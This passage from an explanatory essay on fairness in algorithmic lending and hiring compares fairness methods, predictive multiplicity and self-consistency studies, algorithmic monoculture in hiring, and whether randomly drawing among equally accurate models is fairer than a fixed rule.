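Referral also affects the two groups unequally. If the lender refers everyone with a chance of repayment between 40% and 75%, it refers 24% of group A and 60% of group B. Referred applicants wait longer, and their answer may depend on which loan officer picks up the file. If it does, the lender has reintroduced the chance it wanted to avoid, in a form that nobody can measure in advance.

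### How the methods compare

| Method | Needs the group for each decision? | Remaining gap | Accuracy | Who bears the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | No | Close to the mixture's on test data | Close to the mixture's | People whose answer differs under the chosen model |
| Best model from a run | No | Depends on the run | Better than the last model in 4 of 7 tests | The same |
| Xian and Zhao, noise off | Optional | Not measured | Not measured | People between the old and new thresholds, and people in ties |
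| Hou and Zhang | Optional | About 3 points on average on Adult, with 4 permitted | 0.1 points lower than with 10 permitted | People between the old and new thresholds |
| OptFair, most probable answer | No | 0.7 to 5.9 points, with 0.1 permitted | About 0.1 points higher than the randomised version | People whose best answers had similar values |
| Reject option | Yes | Depends on the width of the band | No comparable figure | Borderline applicants, who gain in one group and lose in the other |
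| Referral | Not necessarily | Depends on the new information | Can rise | People who wait and supply documents |

Fixed thresholds make an all-or-nothing change for the people they affect, but a fixed boundary is easier to plan for than a random one. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2017) points out that someone who wants to be nearly certain of a good result under a random boundary has to find out how the boundary is drawn and then clear the usual cut-off by a safe distance.

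Allowing a gap between two groups' true positive rates also leaves some people worse off. If 10,000 people in the group with the lower rate would repay, a gap of 4 percentage points means 400 fewer of them get loans than would at the other group's rate. A lottery that closed the gap would remove this shortfall, though it might do so partly by lowering the other group's rate.

The figures in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Several of the papers use the Adult data, for example, but Hou and Zhang report results for equal opportunity, while OptFair's comparison of fixed and randomised rules uses demographic parity and a different split of the data. Xian and Zhao test the reductions method, but in its randomised form. A useful comparison would run grid search, thresholds without noise, OptFair's fixed rules and a hashed mixture on the same data with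 the same permitted gap. It would also count how many people get a different decision under each, which accuracy and group gaps don't measure.

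## Whether a fixed rule is any less arbitrary

People can also get a different decision when the lender retrains its model by the same method with a new random seed. Because of predictive multiplicity, the new model may be exactly as accurate as the old one and still reject some applicants the old one approved. A lender with a single fixed model has, in effect, drawn it from the models its training could have produced. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares this to a coin flip by the developer.

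As with a hashed rule, applicants had the same chance as if the lender had drawn a model at random on the day they applied. But this draw took place months earlier, and nobody recorded it as a draw.

### How many decisions depend on the draw

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this matters. For each task they trained 101 models, each on a different random sample of the training data, and compared the models' answers for the same test cases. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of the models agree about a person. If B₀ of B models give a no and B₁ give a yes, it is:

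1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. On COMPAS, with random forest models, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of people, it was about 0.5, so a single model's answer was in effect a coin toss. Decisions on the Adult data were much more stable, with most people above 0.9, but less so for men than for women.

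Other estimates for COMPAS vary widely. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* quotes estimates that 44% of cases are affected with linear models and 69.4% with decision trees.

Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found much less disagreement. They studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk that someone will return to prison. Using records of 17,542 releases, they built 78 simple scoring rules with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. For people released in 2019, two rules picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people.

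The models could have agreed much less often. If r of K models are wrong about someone, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. For a given error rate, disagreement is greatest when the same number of models are wrong about each person. In that case, 78 models that are each wrong about 35% of people, roughly the error rate here, would agree only 54% of the time. The Catalan models agreed far more often because they mostly made mistakes about the same people, even though they weighted the same facts quite differently.

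Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as that progress in rehabilitation could never raise anyone's risk score, narrowed the choice of models. They also trained every model on the same records, whereas Cooper and colleagues varied the sample, so their models' predictions should differ less. Even so, the choice of model could change the prediction for about 560 of the 1,881 people in the test.

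### Whether fairness methods make it worse

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness*, show that a fairness constraint can leave more room for disagreement between models, even though it rules some of them out. An earlier version of the paper, *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, gives an example with a single score. Without a constraint, one threshold is best, but its average gap in error rates is 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.1. Two other thresholds, one on each side of it, meet the limit and are as accurate as each other. The developer has to choose between them, and that choice determines the decision for everyone whose score lies between the two.

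The researchers trained ten models with different random seeds, then applied fairness methods to each. One task used Brazilian college entrance exams and grouped students by race. The methods cut the average gap in error rates from 28 points to 4 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. But under the reductions method and reject-option classification, scores became more stable for about half the students and much less stable for the other half. In another task, predicting students' performance, the corrected models agreed on roughly half the students, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin flip.

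Not every method had this effect. In the Brazilian test, models corrected by another method agreed on 90% of students. A stricter constraint made little difference, so a lender can't avoid the problem by tolerating a larger gap.

The reductions method returns a mixture of classifiers, so applicants can face two random draws. The random seed partly determines their chance of approval when the lender trains the mixture, and a second draw determines the decision when they apply.

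The instability can also affect some groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) reports that, in a test on photographs of faces, the share of people with low self-consistency was twice as high among Asian people as in any other racial group. In a test that classified online comments as toxic or not, about 68% of comments that mentioned Muslims could be labelled differently depending on the choice of model. The paper also found more disagreement after thresholds were adjusted to equalise accuracy between groups.

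### Averaging, abstaining and the benefit of the doubt

A lender can reduce the influence of the seed by training several models and averaging their scores. Long and colleagues prove that the chance of two such averages differing by a given amount shrinks exponentially as each includes more models. In their tests, it took 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on data about US high-school students to make the fair models as stable as the uncorrected ones. The averages stayed fair in these tests, but the theory doesn't guarantee this, because averaging fair models can produce an unfair one.

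Averaging helps least when the models are evenly split. If 51 of 101 models approve an applicant, a majority vote gives a yes, but a slightly different set of models could easily give a no. Cooper and colleagues therefore let the program abstain when self-consistency is below 0.75, so it decides only if at least 87 of the 101 models agree. On the Adult data, the error rate fell from 17% for a typical single model to 8% for the people who still received a decision. For those who did not, the models would have been wrong nearly 40% of the time. However, abstaining leaves many cases undecided. On COMPAS, with random forests, the program would abstain for almost half of the people.

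Cooper and colleagues also tried taking a majority vote within many groups of models and abstaining only if the groups disagreed too much. This left fewer people without a decision, but the error rate on Adult fell only to 14%.

Their most surprising finding is that once they had dealt with the instability, error rates were nearly equal between groups in almost every task, without any fairness method. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3.0 percentage points. If this holds for a lender's data, the lender may not need the correction that leads to a lottery. But the figures leave out everyone for whom the program abstained, who still need a decision. Nearly equal error rates also don't imply equal approval rates, so a lender that wants demographic parity would still face the same problem.

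When the 78 models disagree about a prisoner's risk, Singh and Castillo use the lowest score, in line with the legal principle that doubt should benefit the defendant. They describe this rule as a built-in appeal, since prisoners rarely have the information to show that an equally good model would have treated them better.

| Results for people released in 2019 | Typical single model | Lowest-risk rule |
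|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Predicted to return to prison, among those who didn't | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Not predicted to return, among those who did | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Average accuracy over the two outcomes | 70.0% | 70.6% |

The single models in the table didn't go through the search for smaller gaps between groups. Most of the gain in accuracy comes from predicting the more common outcome more often, since 71% of these people didn't return. The lowest-risk rule still did better on the last measure than averaging the models, picking one at random or using the highest score. But its result depends on how many models the developer trains, because each additional model can lower someone's score but never raise it. The rule also can't help an employer fill a single vacancy when different models favour different candidates.

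In the survey for *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, respondents disliked both lotteries and the usual practice of picking one model and ignoring the others. They preferred to let a human expert decide when models disagree.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether an arbitrary choice between models affects experts' decisions. Working with a selective US university on 19,545 applications, they built two equally accurate models from slightly different past data. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. On average, showing them the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

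This is good evidence that human judgement can keep differences between models from changing decisions, but the setting made that easier. Officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anybody. A lender that approves everyone above a threshold has no comparable safeguard, so changing its model can change who is approved.

### When everyone uses the same model

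Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by a single lender or employer doesn't in itself wrong anyone. A computer program follows rules, so its decisions aren't arbitrary in the sense of following none. An applicant could more plausibly complain that the lender's model picks borrowers badly. But this complaint assumes that the lender has a duty to pursue its own profit well, and Creel and Hellman see no such duty.

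They give the same answer to the demand that like cases be treated alike. People are alike only relative to some purpose. If the purpose is to find people who will repay, a model that approves only one of two equally good borrowers is just less effective than it could be.

There are exceptions. A lender wrongs people if, for example, it discriminates by race or breaks a promise about how it will decide. A lender that has publicly committed to equal opportunity may have made such a promise to people who would repay. Criminal courts have a separate duty to be accurate.

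Creel and Hellman think the moral problem begins when the same rule shuts someone out everywhere. They imagine a model that rejects Williams College graduates because the few in its training data all happened to default. If only one lender uses the model, a good borrower from Williams can go elsewhere, but not if every lender uses it. Such exclusion needs a justification, and an accident in the data doesn't provide one. Even an accurate rule may be unjustified, since helping companies make money might not be a good enough reason to close a whole sector to someone.

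Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to ten employers, and each employer's model wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants.

| Wrongful rejections per person | People: one shared model | People: ten independent models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 349 |
| One | 0 | 387 |
| Two to nine | 0 | 264 |
| All ten | 100 | Practically none |

Either way, there are 1,000 wrongful rejections on average. With a shared model, they all fall on the same 100 people. With independent models, the chance that all ten employers reject a particular person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

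Independence also has a drawback. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly approves 10% of people who would default. If the lenders share a model, 10% of those people can borrow, but if their models are independent, 65% can find at least one lender that will approve them.

Companies can make the same mistakes without buying the same product. Creel and Hellman point out that image classifiers trained on one popular collection of photographs share errors that come from the collection, such as relying too heavily on the background. One photograph of a squirrel leaning on a wet stone is classified with high confidence as a sea lion. Companies that train on the same credit records could likewise refuse the same people.

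### Evidence from hiring

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the same supplier, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not, based on how they played. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The paper counts these as rejections because employers rarely considered those applicants further.

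Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and again found more people rejected everywhere than would be expected if the decisions were independent.

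Different employers shared 42 of the models, so some rejections were bound to repeat, but few people applied to two employers that shared a model. More often, rejections repeated because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and used them for every application in that time, so similar models scored the same results.

In a simulation with 939 of the applicants and 495 models, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited applicants to jobs connected with those they had sought, it took 25 applications to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

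The data can't show how many of these rejections were mistakes, because weaker candidates would be rejected more often even if every employer judged them independently and well. Bommasani and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the rejections looked independent. But Kline and colleagues had made the applications about equally attractive, so differences in merit could hardly have made the rejections correlated.

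Language models may create the same problem without a common supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models' errors are strongly correlated, and warns that applicants could be screened out systematically. In a small test, *You Are Rejected!* (2025) asked nine language models to act as recruiters. Seven recommended a reference candidate with reservations. The other two recommended the candidate strongly, but they gave every candidate that rating, so their disagreement was of little use as a second opinion.

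### Whether sharing a model leaves more people out

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however many models employers use. Using different models only changes who those ten are. Even when employers share a model, an applicant rejected by one can be hired by another, because once the first employer has hired its top choice, the next can hire the runner-up.

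They also do not accept that using several models must be fairer because it gives more people a chance. Suppose that, based on merit, two candidates should have a 90% and a 10% chance of being chosen. Always choosing the better candidate is closer to that ideal than giving each a 50% chance.

This reply is strong when the number of jobs is fixed. It is weaker for loans, because a lender that approves everyone above a threshold can approve one person without rejecting another. Independent models can then help more good borrowers find a loan, although they also help more bad ones.

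Employers have their own reason to avoid copying each other, because when they all follow a shared ranking, they compete to interview the same people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the overall result can improve greatly if employers account for this competition instead of just interviewing the top scorers.

### Drawing from a diverse set of models

Creel and Hellman recommend a remedy that Nina Grgić-Hlača, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues proposed in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. The decision-maker trains a diverse set of models and picks one at random for each case, much as courts assign cases to judges. Creel and Hellman imagine 1,000 applicants, ten of them well qualified. One model finds all ten except Juan, and an equally good one finds all except Alice. Juan never gets an interview if every employer uses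 the first model, but he and Alice both have a chance at every employer if each employer picks one of the two models at random.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues show that the draw can also spread chances more evenly within a group. In their example, two models each approve half of the men and half of the women, so both satisfy demographic parity. The models approve the same men but opposite halves of the women. Choosing between the models with equal probability gives every woman a 50% chance of approval, while half of the men are always approved and the other half never are. Comparing the two groups' approval rates would not reveal this difference.

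Mixing fair models preserves equal approval and true positive rates, but not equal precision, the share of approved people who repay. Suppose one model has a precision of 80% in both groups and approves 100 people in group A and 10 in group B. Another has a precision of 60% in both groups and approves 10 people in group A and 100 in group B. If each model is chosen with equal probability, the expected number of repayments divided by the expected number of approvals is 78% for group A and 62% for group B.

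Drawing at random among equally accurate models does not reduce expected accuracy, whereas the lottery for equalised odds does. The lottery by disagreement that Jain, Creel and Wilson tested on unemployment records rests on the same idea. But a draw helps only people about whom the models disagree. If every other model would also reject 50 of the 100 people whom the shared model wrongly rejects, those 50 are still rejected. In Catalonia, where the models mostly made the same mistakes, a draw would have changed little for most of the people they misjudged.

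Drawing at random also counteracts averaging. Averaging makes the decision about each person more stable, but if every employer uses the same average, someone rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by all.

### What still separates an open lottery from a hidden one

A lender that runs an open lottery knows the odds because it set them. With a fixed model, it could estimate an applicant's odds of approval only by training many other models. Even with 101 models, the estimate for an applicant approved by about half of them would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Applicants cannot make this estimate themselves.

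With an open lottery, the lender can also decide when applicants may draw again. A fixed model gives the same answer until the lender retrains it. If the possible models are evenly split on an applicant, retraining gives that applicant a 50% chance of a different answer, even if nothing in their file has changed. The lender may have retrained for unrelated reasons, and neither the lender nor the applicant is likely to think of it as a second draw.

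The fixed model does make a refusal easier for the lender to explain. The lender can point to something in the file, such as low income, instead of a lost draw, and this may be a true account of how the model reached its answer. But it doesn't explain why the lender used that model when an equally accurate one would have approved the loan. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* cites an argument that the existence of such a model makes a refusal harder to justify under US credit law.

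A hidden draw is also easier to rig. A dishonest developer can try different seeds, just as they could try different hash functions, until one favours a friend, and the chosen model's accuracy would not reveal the rigging. The lender could prevent this by committing to a seed in advance, but it would first have to recognise that choosing a seed is a draw.

The choice need not be arbitrary, however. Singh and Castillo searched among models of nearly equal accuracy for those with the smallest gaps between groups. A developer who does this has a reason to prefer one model to another, although several may still tie.

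Defenders of fixed rules can reply that a fixed model at least allows correction and precedent. If an applicant shows that the model penalises Williams graduates because of a quirk in the data, the lender can correct the error for all of them. A successful appeal then helps everyone with the same kind of file, whereas winning a coin toss helps only the winner. Hedden and Raghavan make a related argument for a shared model, which is that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every outcome comes from one ranking.

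A lottery allows some of this too, since a reviewer can correct the odds for everyone in a band. A precedent about a fixed model may last only until the lender retrains the model, unless someone checks that the new one respects it. Correction works best for identifiable errors, such as the one about Williams. It helps a refused applicant much less if half of the equally accurate models would have approved them, because the refusal may contain no error.
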